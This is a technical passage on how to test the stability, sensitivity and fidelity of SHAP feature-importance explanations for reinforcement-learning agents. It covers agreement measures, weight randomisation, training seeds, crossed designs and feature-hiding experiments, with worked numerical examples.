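Repeating a SHAP calculation with new background data shows how precise the values are for a given policy and state. An analyst can learn more from three other tests. Feature importance should stay about the same when the agent plays new episodes. The SHAP values should change about as much as the action does after a small change to the state. The explanation should change a great deal if random numbers replace the network's learned weights. Each of these tests needs a measure of how similar two explanations are.

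### Measuring agreement

Four measures cover most purposes:

- Rank correlation compares the order of the features by absolute SHAP value. If $d_j$ is the difference between feature $j$'s ranks in two explanations of $M$ features, and there are no ties, Spearman's rank correlation is $1-\frac{6\sum_j d_j^2}{M(M^2-1)}$. It is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones.
- Top-k overlap is the number of features among the k strongest in both explanations, divided by the number among the k strongest in at least one.
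- Sign agreement is the share of features whose SHAP values have the same sign in both explanations.
- Scaled squared error is the root mean squared difference that Engelhardt and colleagues used for estimation error, in units of the command's standard deviation.

These measures can contradict one another. Suppose that three runs explain the same torque, which is 0.70 above its average, and that the torque's standard deviation is 0.5:

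| Feature | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.08 | −0.16 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.09 | −0.12 |
| 4 | −0.08 | −0.11 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.06 | 0.14 | −0.02 |

Between runs 1 and 2, the ranks differ by 0, 3, 1, 1 and 3. The squares add up to 20, so the rank correlation is 1 − (6 × 20)/(5 × 24) = 0. The full comparison is:

| Measure | Runs 1 and 2 | Runs 1 and 3 |
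|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation | 0 | 1 |
| Top-3 overlap | 0.2 | 1 |
| Sign agreement | 1 | 0.2 |
| Scaled squared error | 0.08 | 0.51 |

Runs 1 and 2 differ only in how they order four weak features. Runs 1 and 3 rank the features in the same order but give opposite directions for the effect of four of the five on the torque. A stability test should therefore compare ranks to support a reported ranking, and signs to support a claim that a feature raises the torque.

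Hwang and colleagues also use rank-biased overlap, which gives more weight to the top of the ranking. With their settings, the overlap between runs 1 and 2 is 0.81, because feature 1 ranks first in both.

Knowing what score unrelated explanations would get also helps in interpreting a stability score. Two random orderings of Swimmer's eight features have an average top-3 overlap of 0.26, compared with 0.07 for Ant's 27 features. In *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, Huber, Limmer and André checked their similarity measures on 100 pairs of random maps and adjusted the settings until the averages were close to zero.

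### Repeating the explanation on fresh episodes

To test whether feature importance is stable, the analyst runs the same policy in new episodes and calculates the importance again with the same background data. Any difference then comes mainly from the states being explained. Engelhardt and colleagues explained the same states in all five repetitions, so their repetitions don't show this variation.

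Successive states are nearly identical, so the analyst should compare whole episodes rather than random halves of a pool of states. Suppose one feature's importance exceeds another's by an average of 0.03 over ten episodes, and the gap has a standard deviation of 0.06 between episodes. The average gap has a standard error of 0.06/√10 ≈ 0.019, so it is about 1.6 standard errors from zero and the order of the two features is uncertain. With 40 episodes and the same average and standard deviation, it would be about 3.2 standard errors from zero.

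The choice of states matters most when the analyst can explain only a few. Huber and colleagues looked for ten Pac-Man states on which 28 versions of a saliency method would rank in the same order as they did on 1,000 states. Their best selections came from an algorithm set to pick very different states. When they let it pick similar ones, its selections did worse than random states.

Agreement between episodes is evidence of stability only in the states the agent usually visits. Swimmer repeats its stroke about every 35 steps, so a 1,000-step episode contains nearly 30 similar strokes. SHAP importance could be very stable across such episodes and still differ when the robot starts from an unusual position.

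### Small changes to the state

Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *XRL-Bench*, measured how much explanations of agents change when the state changes slightly. They compared seven methods on four tasks with numerical features and five methods on two Atari games. Their stability score, Relative Input Stability, is

$$\max_{x'}\frac{\left\lVert (e_x-e_{x'})/e_x\right\rVert}{\max\big(\left\lVert (x-x')/x\right\rVert,\ \epsilon_{\min}\big)}.$$

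Here $x$ is the original state, $x'$ is a nearby state, and $e_x$ and $e_{x'}$ are their explanations. The small constant $\epsilon_{\min}$ prevents division by zero. The score is the largest ratio of the relative change in the explanation to the relative change in the state, so a lower score means a more stable explanation.

The formula leaves out the action. Suppose Swimmer's tip velocity rises from 1.00 to 1.01, and its SHAP value rises from 0.30 to 0.36 while the others stay the same. The state has changed by 1 per cent and the explanation by 20 per cent, so the ratio is 20. But if the torque also rose by 0.06, the sum of the SHAP values had to rise by the same amount, so the high ratio comes from the policy's sensitivity.

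This follows from efficiency. With fixed background data, the changes in the SHAP values always add up to the change in the output:

$$\sum_j \Delta\phi_j=\Delta f.$$

An analyst can therefore calculate how much the explanation changed beyond what the action required:

$$E=\sum_j|\Delta\phi_j|-|\Delta f|.$$

In the example, $E$ is 0.06 − 0.06 = 0. If instead the torque had stayed the same and an angle's SHAP value had fallen from 0.30 to 0.24, $E$ would be 0.12. The two cases would differ less clearly in Relative Input Stability, with ratios of 20 and 28.

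XRL-Bench does not include a score of this kind, and $E$ is a suggestion rather than an established measure. It has several limitations:

- If the policy outputs $x_1-x_2$ and both features rise by 0.1, the action stays the same, but the SHAP values should change by 0.1 and −0.1. Changing one feature at a time avoids this problem.
- Interactions between features can make $E$ positive even for exact SHAP values.
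- Conditional values can change even if the policy ignores the changed feature. In the earlier example of a policy that outputs only position, the conditional values are $p-\rho v/2$ for position and $\rho v/2$ for velocity. With a correlation of 0.8, raising the velocity by 0.1 moves 0.04 of credit from position to velocity, although the action is unchanged.

A large $E$ is therefore a reason to examine a state more closely, but it doesn't prove that the explanation is wrong. The analyst should also calculate $E$ for repeated explanations of the unchanged state, where $E$ comes entirely from the estimator's randomness.

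The main SHAP-based method in XRL-Bench, TabularSHAP, doesn't explain the agent's network directly. It records the agent's states and actions, trains an ensemble of decision trees to predict the actions, and calculates SHAP values for the trees. DeepSHAP and GradientSHAP instead use the network's internal calculations. Xiong and colleagues report these stability scores, along with those of integrated gradients, another method that uses the network directly:

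| Method | Dunk City Dynasty (520 features) | Lunar Lander (8) | Cart Pole (4) | Flappy Bird (12) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabularSHAP | 1.02 | 2.65 | 30.73 | 11.40 |
| DeepSHAP | 1.26 | 2.62 | 21.10 | 7.36 |
| GradientSHAP | 1.42 | 3.13 | 18.52 | 10.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.47 | 2.80 | 13.71 | 10.34 |

They conclude that DeepSHAP was the most stable, but it has the best score in only two of these four tasks. Scores from different tasks aren't comparable, because dividing by SHAP values or features close to zero can inflate either part of the formula. TabularSHAP also has a built-in advantage, because the output of a decision tree changes only when a feature crosses a threshold. A small change in the state therefore often leaves its SHAP values exactly the same, even if the agent's action changes.

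Some papers use "stability" to describe the agent's performance rather than its explanation. In *SHAP-Guided Kernel Actor-Critic for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Shan and colleagues (2026) trained agents that use the SHAP values of their value function to weight features during learning. They then added random noise to the states and recorded the return. On a two-legged walking task, the highest noise level reduced the average return of one version from 279.2 to 273.0, and that of SAC, a standard algorithm, from 313.5 to 251.7.

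The noise tests are evidence that the new agent tolerates noise, but Li and colleagues didn't compare its SHAP values with and without noise. Their noise tables contain only returns, and an agent could earn the same return with noise while its SHAP values shifted credit from one feature to another. The paper also presents a theoretical result on the stability of the SHAP values.

### SHAP values over the course of an episode

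An agent's SHAP values also change from step to step, and these changes are easy to misread. Engelhardt and colleagues plotted the values for about 70 steps of Swimmer, or roughly two strokes. For the first rotor, the SHAP value of the tip's sideways velocity started high, dropped sharply below zero around step 10, and rose again around step 25.

Engelhardt and colleagues interpret the velocity as making a large contribution throughout, with the same sign as the torque. They warn against concluding that the velocity's role suddenly changed, because the torque itself jumped at the same moments and the SHAP values have to add up to the difference between the torque and its average.

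For example, suppose the average torque is 0 and the torque switches from 0.9 to −0.9. If the velocity's SHAP value switches from 0.6 to −0.6, the velocity accounts for two-thirds of the torque both before and after the switch.

This share becomes unstable when the torque is close to its average. An analyst could instead measure how each SHAP value varies with the action $a$ over many steps:

$$b_j=\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(\phi_j,a)}{\operatorname{Var}(a)}.$$

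By efficiency, the features' $b_j$ add up to 1. If the velocity's $b_j$ is about 0.67 in every stroke, the jumps don't indicate a change in how the policy uses the velocity. If $b_j$ falls from 0.67 to 0.2 later in the episode, the analyst has a better reason to look for a change, such as a new phase of the task.

A plot of SHAP values over time should therefore also show the action. In 2021, Liessner and colleagues introduced a diagram for a simulated car that plots the car's inputs against the distance travelled and colours them by their SHAP values. Engelhardt and colleagues find this diagram very helpful for that simple task but harder to apply to agents with several commands.

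### Randomising the network's weights

An explanation can be stable because it barely depends on what the agent learned. To check for this, Huber and colleagues replaced the weights of four Atari agents with random ones, one layer at a time, starting with the output layer. After each replacement, they compared the new saliency maps with the original ones in 1,000 states per game. Low similarity would indicate that the maps depended on the learned weights. They also compared each map with an inverted copy and kept the higher similarity, so that a reversed sign alone would not count as a change.

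Huber and colleagues tested five methods that alter parts of the screen and record the effect on the network's output. SHAP was not among them, but LIME was, and like KernelSHAP it fits a weighted linear model to the outputs for partly hidden inputs. Most of the methods passed, but Noise Sensitivity, which blurs small circles of the screen and measures the change in the outputs for all actions, did not. Randomizing the output layer changed its maps little, even though this layer has the greatest influence on the agent's decision. When the researchers measured only the output for the chosen action, the maps depended much more on the learned weights.

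LIME's maps seemed to fail on one of the three similarity measures, which compares the edges in two images. Huber and colleagues attribute this to the measure rather than to LIME's explanations. LIME divides the screen into the same patches whatever the weights are, so the edges between patches remain even if the importance of each patch changes. The other two measures, including rank correlation, did not have this problem.

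Afifi (2026), in *Two Black Boxes, One Solver*, applied a different version of the test to networks that plan delivery routes for 50 customers. This version alters the customer the explanation ranks highest, measures how often the network's next choice changes, and divides that rate by the rate for a copy of the network with random weights. A ratio near 1 means the explanation is no better at finding influential customers in the trained network than in the random one. The ratio also depends on how easily the random network's choice changes, so it isn't purely a measure of the explanation.

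Networks that encode the delivery problem as a graph did better on this test than an attention-based baseline. Afifi used simple gradients, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, from which DeepSHAP was developed, but not SHAP itself. The methods' attributions for the baseline's decisions differed. Simple gradients assigned about 60 per cent of the attribution to vehicle capacity and customer demand, while integrated gradients assigned more than 40 per cent to delivery time windows.

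For KernelSHAP, some similarity after randomisation is normal. A linear policy's marginal SHAP values multiply each weight by the feature's distance from its average, so a feature with an unusual value tends to rank high whatever the weights are. Suppose that one feature is 2 standard deviations from its average and another is 0.1, and that both weights come from the same normal distribution around zero. The first feature then has the larger absolute SHAP value with probability

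$$\frac{2}{\pi}\arctan(20)\approx 0.97.$$

Requiring a rank correlation of zero would therefore be too strict. A better test compares the trained agent with several random copies of the network. Repeated explanations of the trained agent should agree with each other much more than they agree with explanations of the random copies. If the two levels of agreement are similar, the ranking mostly reflects which features have unusual values rather than what the agent learned.

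### Fidelity to the agent's action

An explanation can pass all these tests and still rank the wrong features highest. Fidelity scores check for this by changing the top-ranked features and measuring the effect. *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes fidelity as a change in the agent's performance, whereas XRL-Bench measures the change in the agent's output for individual states.

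Two of the XRL-Bench scores measure how often the agent still chooses the same action after some features are set to zero. The action should rarely stay the same when those features are important and should often stay the same when they are unimportant. The other two scores measure how much the output changes when a little random noise is added to the features. Each score is an average over different numbers of changed features.

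TabularSHAP had the best result in seven of the eight comparisons that set features to zero. In Cart Pole, for example, the agent kept its action in 13 per cent of cases when the important features were set to zero and in 96 per cent when the unimportant ones were. But by the noise measure, TabularSHAP's ranking was the wrong way round, because noise in the features it ranked as important moved the output by 0.45 on average, while noise in the unimportant ones moved it by 0.52. For DeepSHAP, the corresponding figures were 0.65 and 0.32.

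Xiong and colleagues attribute TabularSHAP's weaker results to the imprecision of tests that use noise. Another possible reason is that its trees learned only which action the agent chose. They may reproduce that choice well without showing how the network's outputs respond to small changes. The scores are also somewhat inflated for all the methods that produce negative values, because Xiong and colleagues ranked the features by both signed and absolute value and kept the better result.

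Huber and colleagues also found that the results depended on the details of the test. They started with a fully hidden screen and uncovered about 1.2 per cent of it at a time, beginning with the pixels that the saliency map ranked highest. A good map should quickly restore the network's original output. For Pac-Man, maps made by covering patches of the screen in black scored 3.08 when the hidden pixels were black, compared with 0.53 for random maps. When the hidden pixels had random colours, the same maps scored 0.54, worse than the 0.85 for random maps. Maps made with grey patches did well with random colours and poorly with black.

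No method did well in all versions of this test. The best method also depended on whether Huber and colleagues measured the estimated value of the state or the advantage of the chosen action over the others. A test that fills in hidden features from the same background data as the explanation is likely to give SHAP a favourable score, so it is worth repeating the test with another replacement rule that makes sense for the task.

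An explanation can also prove useful by leading engineers to a fault they can confirm. Xiong and colleagues describe a computer-controlled fighter in the game *Naraka: Bladepoint* that often repeated a basic attack instead of following it with a special move. According to TabularSHAP, the main reason was a feature marking the special move as unavailable. Engineers traced this to a programming error in which the game failed to register that the fighter was still on the ground after an attack. After they fixed it, the agents learned the combination.

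## Testing stability across training seeds and environments

An explanation that is stable for one trained agent may not hold for another agent produced by the same code. To make a claim about how agents of that type use a feature, researchers need to train several with different seeds and explain each separately, though one agent is enough for a claim about that agent alone. Seeds affect most neural networks, but they usually matter more in reinforcement learning.

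### How early random choices shape the later data

A classifier's training seed typically fixes its initial weights and the order of the examples, but every run learns from the same dataset. A reinforcement-learning agent collects its own data by acting, so runs with different seeds can learn from different data. If one Swimmer agent starts by bending its front joint and another by bending its rear joint, they reach different states and learn different things, which makes their later data differ too.

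A simple model shows why more training doesn't necessarily cancel these early differences. Suppose an agent can reach a goal by two equally good routes, left or right. It keeps a tally for each route, starting at 1, and chooses a route with probability proportional to its tally. After each episode, it adds 1 to the tally of the route it took. After 1,000 episodes, every number of left turns from 0 to 1,000 is equally likely. An agent that tossed a fair coin each time would go left about 500 times, with a standard deviation of about 16.

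Real training algorithms are more complicated, but many have a similar feedback loop in which the agent takes rewarded actions more often and then learns less about the alternatives. A sensor that is useful only on the left route could be important to one agent and irrelevant to another.

Tanaka and Mahmood (2026), in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much returns vary between seeds. They trained 100 agents on each of 59 simulated control tasks with each of two common algorithms, PPO and SAC. They measured spread as the gap between the 5th and 95th percentiles of performance, as a share of the task's full range. This spread was at most 5 per cent in their supervised comparisons, which included image classifiers, but was often much larger for agents. About 30 per cent of the PPO runs failed on a task where the agent must swing a pendulum upright.

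Performance here means the average return over all of training, so part of the spread reflects how quickly the agents learned. Agents that learned at different speeds could still end up with similar policies.

### From a few runs to many

Researchers began to take seeds seriously because of their effect on returns. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017), Henderson, Islam and colleagues trained ten HalfCheetah agents with the same algorithm and settings, changing only the seed. They split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group's returns over the course of training. The averages differed significantly (p = 0.0016), as if the groups had used different algorithms. One split isn't enough to estimate how often this happens, but it shows that an average of five runs can be misleading. According to *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018), all the deep reinforcement-learning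 papers that Henderson and colleagues reviewed, including their own, used five seeds or fewer.

Agarwal, Schwarzer and Castro (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, found that most published benchmark results still compared average or median scores without accounting for the small number of runs. They recommended reporting confidence intervals and the distribution of scores, along with the interquartile mean, which is the average of the middle half of the results. The interquartile mean is less suitable for feature importance, because if a quarter of the agents rely on a different sensor, it may leave them out.

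Tanaka and Mahmood describe current best practice as running enough independent trials. They also warn against using a confidence interval for the average to describe how much agents differ. The interval shrinks as the number of runs grows, even if the agents vary just as much.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) advises researchers to run several seeds and save enough information to rerun each one. It adds that software settings meant to make runs exactly repeatable may not cover every operation, so the same seed won't always reproduce the same agent. Anyone who publishes an explanation should therefore save the trained weights as well as the seed.

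### Different policies or noisy explanations

SHAP values can change after retraining because the new agent uses its features differently, as with Agents A and B at the junction, or because the estimates are noisy. If the analyst explained the original agent again, only noise would change the values.

No published study seems to compare SHAP values across agents that differ only in their training seed. The nearest evidence for SHAP comes from supervised models. Hwang and colleagues compared how much the explanations changed with a new training seed and with a new background sample. On the two datasets with fewer than 1,000 rows each, the new seed generally changed the explanations more, although this depended on the model. On the two datasets of about 45,000 rows, the background sample had the larger effect.

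Seeds may still matter even for an agent that learns from millions of steps, because each agent collects its own data, whereas the models in the supervised study shared a dataset.

#### Taxis that drive identically

In *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025) studied agents that behave identically but produce different explanations. The Rashomon effect occurs when several models make the same predictions while relying on different features. The agents in the study control a simulated taxi that must complete five jobs without running out of fuel. They observe ten features, including the taxi's coordinates, its fuel, and the passenger's location and destination.

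Researchers trained 100 networks with different seeds to copy the same optimal policy. They then compared the networks' behaviour exactly using model checking, which works through every state an agent can reach. Of the 100 networks, 82 behaved identically and always completed the five jobs.

Gross and colleagues ranked the features for these 82 networks by how strongly small changes in each feature affected the output. They list 21 networks that share a ranking with at least one other, which suggests that the other 61 each had a unique ranking. The published rankings mostly differ only modestly. In all of them, the feature "done" comes first, fuel comes second or third, and whether a passenger is on board comes fifth. The passenger's location and destination vary more in rank.

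These networks all learned from the same examples, so the differences cannot come from agents collecting different data. The rankings use gradients rather than SHAP values, and the two methods can rank different features first. "Done" presumably marks the end of an episode. If so, it never varies while the taxi is driving, and its SHAP value would be zero if the background data came from those states.

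The replacement rule also affects whether SHAP would find any difference. If the analyst gives the chosen action a probability of 1, the 82 taxis have the same exact conditional values but can have different marginal values, as with the two networks that drive identically on every real road sign.

Such differences can matter when the task changes. Gross and colleagues gave five of the identical taxis more jobs. With seven jobs, their chances of finishing were 0, 1, 0, 0.176 and 0.94. Identical behaviour on one task therefore does not guarantee similar behaviour on another, but the result doesn't show that the feature rankings predicted which taxis would fail.

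#### Comparisons between algorithms

*Climate Change Policy Exploration using Reinforcement Learning* (2022) compared SHAP values for agents trained with different algorithms to manage a simple model of the world's climate and economy. For each agent, it collected 2,000 states that the agent visited and calculated SHAP values for the estimated return in 500 of them. The results varied greatly between types of agent. For one economic variable, low values had high importance for the A2C agent, while high values did for the PPO agent.

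*ReShap* reports the average absolute SHAP values of three agents that play Ms. Pac-Man. The values for the A2C agent were close to zero because it chose the same action throughout the recorded game. When an agent never changes its action, SHAP has almost nothing to divide among the features, so the low values don't indicate a faulty estimate.

Neither comparison isolates the effect of the algorithm. The agents also visited different states, and the same algorithm might have produced a different agent with another seed.

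### A crossed design

An analyst can separate these causes by computing SHAP values for several agents on the states that the other agents visited. The following design combines standard statistical ideas, but nobody seems to have tested it on SHAP values for agents.

1. Train at least five agents with different seeds and the same settings. Keep every agent, including those with low returns.
2. Record the same number of separate episodes for each agent. Use some for background data and the rest for the states to be explained.
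3. Combine the background data from all the agents into one pool. Explain every agent on its own states, on each other agent's states and on an equal mixture of all of them.
4. Repeat each calculation with several background samples from the same pool, and with new explainer seeds if there are too many feature sets to try them all.

Keeping poor agents in the analysis matters because, as *Let's Play Again* (2019) warns, choosing which seeds to report can bias the result. If an analyst trains ten agents and publishes the one whose SHAP plot looks most sensible, the reported explanation depends on the analyst's idea of what is sensible.

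Each comparison changes one thing at a time, except the last, which measures the total effect of retraining:

| What changes | What stays the same | What the difference measures |
|---|---|---|
| Background sample and explainer seed | Agent, states, background pool | Estimation error |
| Agent | States, background pool | How differently the policies respond to the same states |
| States explained | Agent, background pool | The effect of where the features are evaluated |
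| Background pool | Agent, states | The effect of the reference distribution |
| Agent, its states and its background | Task and training settings | The total change after retraining |

Suppose two training runs produce agents that respond to a joint angle in the same way, with a torque of 0.5 times the angle. They differ in how they use other features, so one swings the joint between −0.6 and 0.6 and the other between −0.2 and 0.2. If each joint spends half its time at each end, the average angle is zero, and the angle has an importance of 0.30 for the first agent and 0.10 for the second. On an equal mix of both agents' states, the importance is 0.20 for both. The original difference in importance therefore came from the angles each agent encountered.

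If the background stays the same, the importance on the mixed states is the average of the importances on each agent's states, so it requires no extra SHAP calculations. Five agents, five sets of states and five repetitions give 125 combinations. At 200 states each, that is 25,000 explanations, 25 times as many as Engelhardt and colleagues calculated in minutes for their smaller tasks.

For each of five agents, four-fifths of the mixed states come from the other agents, and a policy may respond strangely to states it has never encountered. A large difference on those states matters little for understanding how an agent behaves in normal use, but it matters more if the agent might be pushed into them.

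*Deterministic Implementations for Reproducibility in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) separately studied individual sources of randomness in training. An analyst could do the same for explanations by keeping the initial weights fixed and changing only the exploratory actions. This would show how much the explanations differ because of the training data.

### An invented example with five seeds

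Suppose that five agents, each explained on its own states, give a velocity feature these importances:

| Agent | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.25 |

Repeated explanations of the same agent have a standard deviation of 0.01. The average importance is 0.21 and the standard deviation between agents is about 0.093. With five agents, the 95 per cent interval for the average is

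$$0.21\pm 2.78\times\frac{0.093}{\sqrt5}\approx 0.21\pm 0.12,$$

or roughly 0.09 to 0.33.

More background data would hardly narrow this interval. If each agent's importance is the average of $R$ explainer runs, the variance between the reported values is approximately

$$\sigma^2_{\text{agents}}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{explainer}}}{R}.$$

With one run per agent, the explainer contributes 0.01² = 0.0001 to the total variance of 0.0087, or about 1 per cent. Removing its noise would reduce the standard deviation only from 0.0933 to 0.0927. Training more agents is more useful. If the standard deviation stayed the same, about 13 agents would halve the width of the interval.

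The average may also be a poor summary. Three agents have an importance between 0.25 and 0.30, the other two are near 0.11, and none is close to the average of 0.21. Tanaka and Mahmood found a similar problem with returns, which were often skewed or had two peaks. In the pendulum task, the range within one standard deviation of the average excluded all the failed runs. The interval above also assumes a roughly normal distribution, so the analyst should report all five importances and treat the interval as a rough guide.

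Five agents are too few to establish that there are two types. If there are two, the true share of agents with high importance could be anywhere from about 15 to 95 per cent. Five seeds can also miss a type completely. If 30 per cent of training runs produce a type, the chance of missing it is about 17 per cent (0.7⁵) with five seeds and about 3 per cent with ten.

The crossed design can help explain the two groups. If all five importances move close to 0.21 on the mixed states, the agents respond to velocity similarly but usually encounter different velocities. If the groups remain, the policies respond to velocity differently, and videos of the agents might show two ways of moving. In either case, the importance of 0.30 is accurate for agent 1 but a poor description of how much velocity matters in the task generally.

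### Changed dynamics, starting states and rewards

The environment is another possible source of variation. If the analyst makes a robot heavier or starts it from another position without retraining it, the policy's network stays the same, and so do its marginal SHAP values for a given state and background. Feature importance may still change because the robot visits different states, and conditional SHAP values may change because the relationship between features changes, as it did for position and velocity in thicker fluid.

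If only the environment's rewards change, a fixed policy that doesn't observe them acts as before, so the explanation of its actions stays the same. The explanation of its return may change, however. For example, multiplying every reward by 10 multiplies the exact SHAP values for the return by 10.

Retraining the agent in the changed environment can alter everything at once. Even multiplying all rewards by the same positive number, which leaves the best policy unchanged, can affect what an agent learns. Henderson and colleagues found that the DDPG algorithm failed to learn HalfCheetah when they multiplied the rewards by less than 0.01. SHAP values for that agent would explain a failed policy, even though the task was essentially the same.

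"Deep Reinforcement Learning That Matters" found that the best algorithm depended on the task. On HalfCheetah, DDPG had an average return of 5,037 and TRPO about 1,255. On Swimmer, DDPG averaged 31 and TRPO 214. Although these results concern returns rather than SHAP values, they are a reason not to assume that an explanation of one robot's policy will apply to another's.

An analyst who compares environments needs several seeds in each. Suppose that the velocity feature has an average importance of 0.21 in the original environment and 0.31 in a version with more friction, with five agents in each and the same standard deviation of 0.093. The difference of 0.10 has a standard error of

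$$0.093\sqrt{\tfrac15+\tfrac15}\approx 0.059,$$

so it is only about 1.7 standard errors from zero. With one agent per environment, the analyst could easily mistake a difference between seeds for an effect of friction.

#### SHAP values for training settings

Kong, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing RL Generalizability in Robotics through SHAP Analysis of Algorithms and Hyperparameters*, studied changed environments on a much larger scale, but they used SHAP to explain the generalisation gap rather than a policy. This gap is an agent's return in the simulator where it trained minus its return in another simulator. The features are the training algorithm and its settings, such as the learning rate and the discount factor.

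One study tested 100 combinations of training settings for each of four algorithms, on four tasks and in both directions between two simulators. With three seeds per combination, this made 9,600 agents. The study then trained a model to predict the gap between simulators from the settings, and calculated SHAP values for that model. For most of the algorithms, a higher learning rate and a lower discount factor tended to reduce the gap. These SHAP values can help someone choose training settings, but they don't show which inputs an agent relies on, such as a joint angle or a velocity.

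The model predicted a gap of −413.57 for the best settings. Kong and colleagues compared this with the closest settings they had tried for each task and direction, where the average gap was −132.58. They report that the predicted direction was correct in all cases, but two of these eight gaps were positive. Much of the average also comes from one HalfCheetah result of −815.73, and the other seven gaps average about −35.

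An agent that does equally badly in both simulators has a gap of zero, so a small gap also doesn't mean the agent is good. Using three seeds makes the measured gaps depend less on chance, but the published results don't separate the effect of the seed from that of the settings.

### Explaining a policy that is still changing

While an agent is still learning, its policy changes slightly with every update, so an accurate explanation can soon be out of date. KernelSHAP has to start again after each update, but FastSVERL's networks can continue training alongside the agent.

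*Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* tests this on a small Mastermind game with eight features, where the approximations can be compared with exact values. Beechey and Şimşek trained the agent and the explanation networks together and explained the agent's predicted return. For every update to the policy, they made 1, 2, 10 or 50 updates to the explanation networks.

The error started low in all four cases because the correct SHAP values and the outputs of the untrained explanation network were both near zero. The correct values were near zero because the untrained agent's predictions did not depend on the features. With one or two explanation updates per policy update, the error later spiked while the agent's return was improving quickly, which suggests that the explanations still described its earlier policy. With 10 or 50 updates, the error stayed relatively low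 throughout.

The experiment compared each explanation with the exact values for the policy at that moment. It therefore tested whether the explanations tracked changes in the policy, as good explanations should, not whether the agent kept using the same features.

Beechey and Şimşek averaged the results over 20 runs, but they removed variation in the agents' training from the error bars, so the bars don't show how much the results would differ for a new agent. Beechey and Şimşek also expect explanations to keep up with a changing policy more easily when the algorithm changes it in small steps, as PPO does, but their experiment used DQN.

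For larger agents, exact SHAP values are not available for checking whether an explanation is out of date. An analyst could instead save the policy at regular intervals and compare the explanation network's values with new KernelSHAP estimates for a few states, provided both use the same replacement rule. These checks should be more frequent when the return or the actions are changing quickly. The analyst should also label each published explanation with the saved version of the policy it applies to.

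## Testing whether important features matter to the return

SHAP feature importance measures how much a feature changes an agent's actions. To find out whether the agent also needs the feature to succeed, an analyst has to run the agent with that feature hidden. Engelhardt and colleagues did this with the six agents they had used to measure estimation error. Their experiment is the most direct evidence on whether SHAP importance predicts a loss of return.

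### Hiding one feature at a time

The procedure was the same for every agent:

1. Run the agent for 10 episodes and take 1,000 background points from them.
2. Calculate SHAP values for 1,000 states from 10 other episodes, and combine them into one importance per feature, scaled by the spread of each command.
3. Replace one feature with its average over those 1,000 states at every step of 100 new episodes, and record the average return. The network's weights stay the same.
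4. Repeat step 3 for every feature, and correlate the returns with the importances.

If importance predicts the loss of return, the correlation should be negative, because the agent should earn least without its most important features.

| Task | Features | Correlation | Squared correlation | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LunarLander | 8 | −0.829 | 0.69 | −0.97 to −0.30 |
| Swimmer | 8 | −0.909 | 0.83 | −0.98 to −0.57 |
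| Hopper | 11 | −0.036 | 0.001 | −0.62 to 0.58 |
| Walker2d | 17 | −0.687 | 0.47 | −0.88 to −0.31 |
| HalfCheetah | 17 | −0.530 | 0.28 | −0.81 to −0.07 |
| Ant | 27 | −0.557 | 0.31 | −0.77 to −0.22 |

Engelhardt and colleagues give the correlations without intervals, so the intervals here come from Fisher's method, which converts a correlation $r$ into $\operatorname{artanh} r$. For $n$ features, the converted value has a standard error of about $1/\sqrt{n-3}$. LunarLander's correlation becomes −1.185, with a standard error of 1/√5 ≈ 0.447, so the interval runs from −2.06 to −0.31. Converting back gives −0.97 to −0.30.

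Five of the six intervals exclude zero, but most are wide. Engelhardt and colleagues observe that the correlation is strongest in the simpler tasks, Swimmer and LunarLander. That may be true, but even the gap between Swimmer and Ant is only about 1.8 standard errors on the converted scale.

In Ant, feature importance accounts for about 31 per cent of the variation in the return. Engelhardt and colleagues found many cases in the more complex tasks where hiding a less important feature lowered the return more than hiding a more important one. An engineer who used the ranking to decide which sensor a robot could do without would often choose badly.

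### Why the features are not independent samples

Fisher's method assumes that each feature is an independent draw from some larger population. Swimmer has only these eight features, and they all belong to a single policy. Their SHAP values must add up to a fixed total, so if one feature receives more credit, others receive less. The features are also physically related, as a joint's angle is to its velocity.

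Some features are nearly duplicates. Walker2d has a left and a right leg, each with three joint angles and three angular velocities. If the two legs behave alike, the 17 features provide only about 11 separate pieces of evidence. With $n=11$, the interval for Walker2d widens from [−0.88, −0.31] to [−0.91, −0.15].

A few features can also dominate a correlation. If seven of eight features had the same importance and return, and the eighth had a higher importance and a lower return, the correlation would be −1, even though the data would contain only one comparison. An analyst should plot the points, report a rank correlation as well, and check how much leaving out each feature in turn changes the result.

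A claim about other agents needs several training seeds, as it does for the importances themselves, with one correlation calculated for each agent. If five Walker2d agents gave correlations of −0.69, −0.45, −0.72, −0.30 and −0.60, the average would be −0.55, with a 95 per cent interval of about −0.77 to −0.33. Unlike the intervals in the table, this one applies to other agents that the same code might produce.

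### Why Hopper collapses

Hopper's return fell drastically, and by almost the same amount, whichever feature Engelhardt and colleagues replaced. That left almost no order for SHAP to predict, so Hopper's near-zero correlation doesn't mean that SHAP ranked the features wrongly.

A milder test might separate the features. Instead of replacing a feature's value $x$ with its average $\bar x$, the analyst could move it part of the way,

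$$x'=(1-\lambda)\,x+\lambda\,\bar x,$$

and raise $\lambda$ from 0 to 1 in small steps. If the robot falls at $\lambda=0.1$ without one feature and only at $\lambda=0.6$ without another, the policy is more sensitive to the former. This is a suggestion, and it changes the question from whether the agent can do without a feature to how precisely it needs to know it.

Engelhardt and colleagues found a possible cause in videos of the episodes. When the return collapsed without a low-importance feature, the robot had usually fallen over (Ant, for example, landed on its back), or the environment had ended the episode because a reading had left its permitted range. The toppling robot described earlier failed in the same way, since a rare change of action was enough to end the episode. It helps to report episode length as well as the return, because a robot that runs well for 200 of 1,000 steps and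 then falls has a different problem from one that runs slowly throughout.

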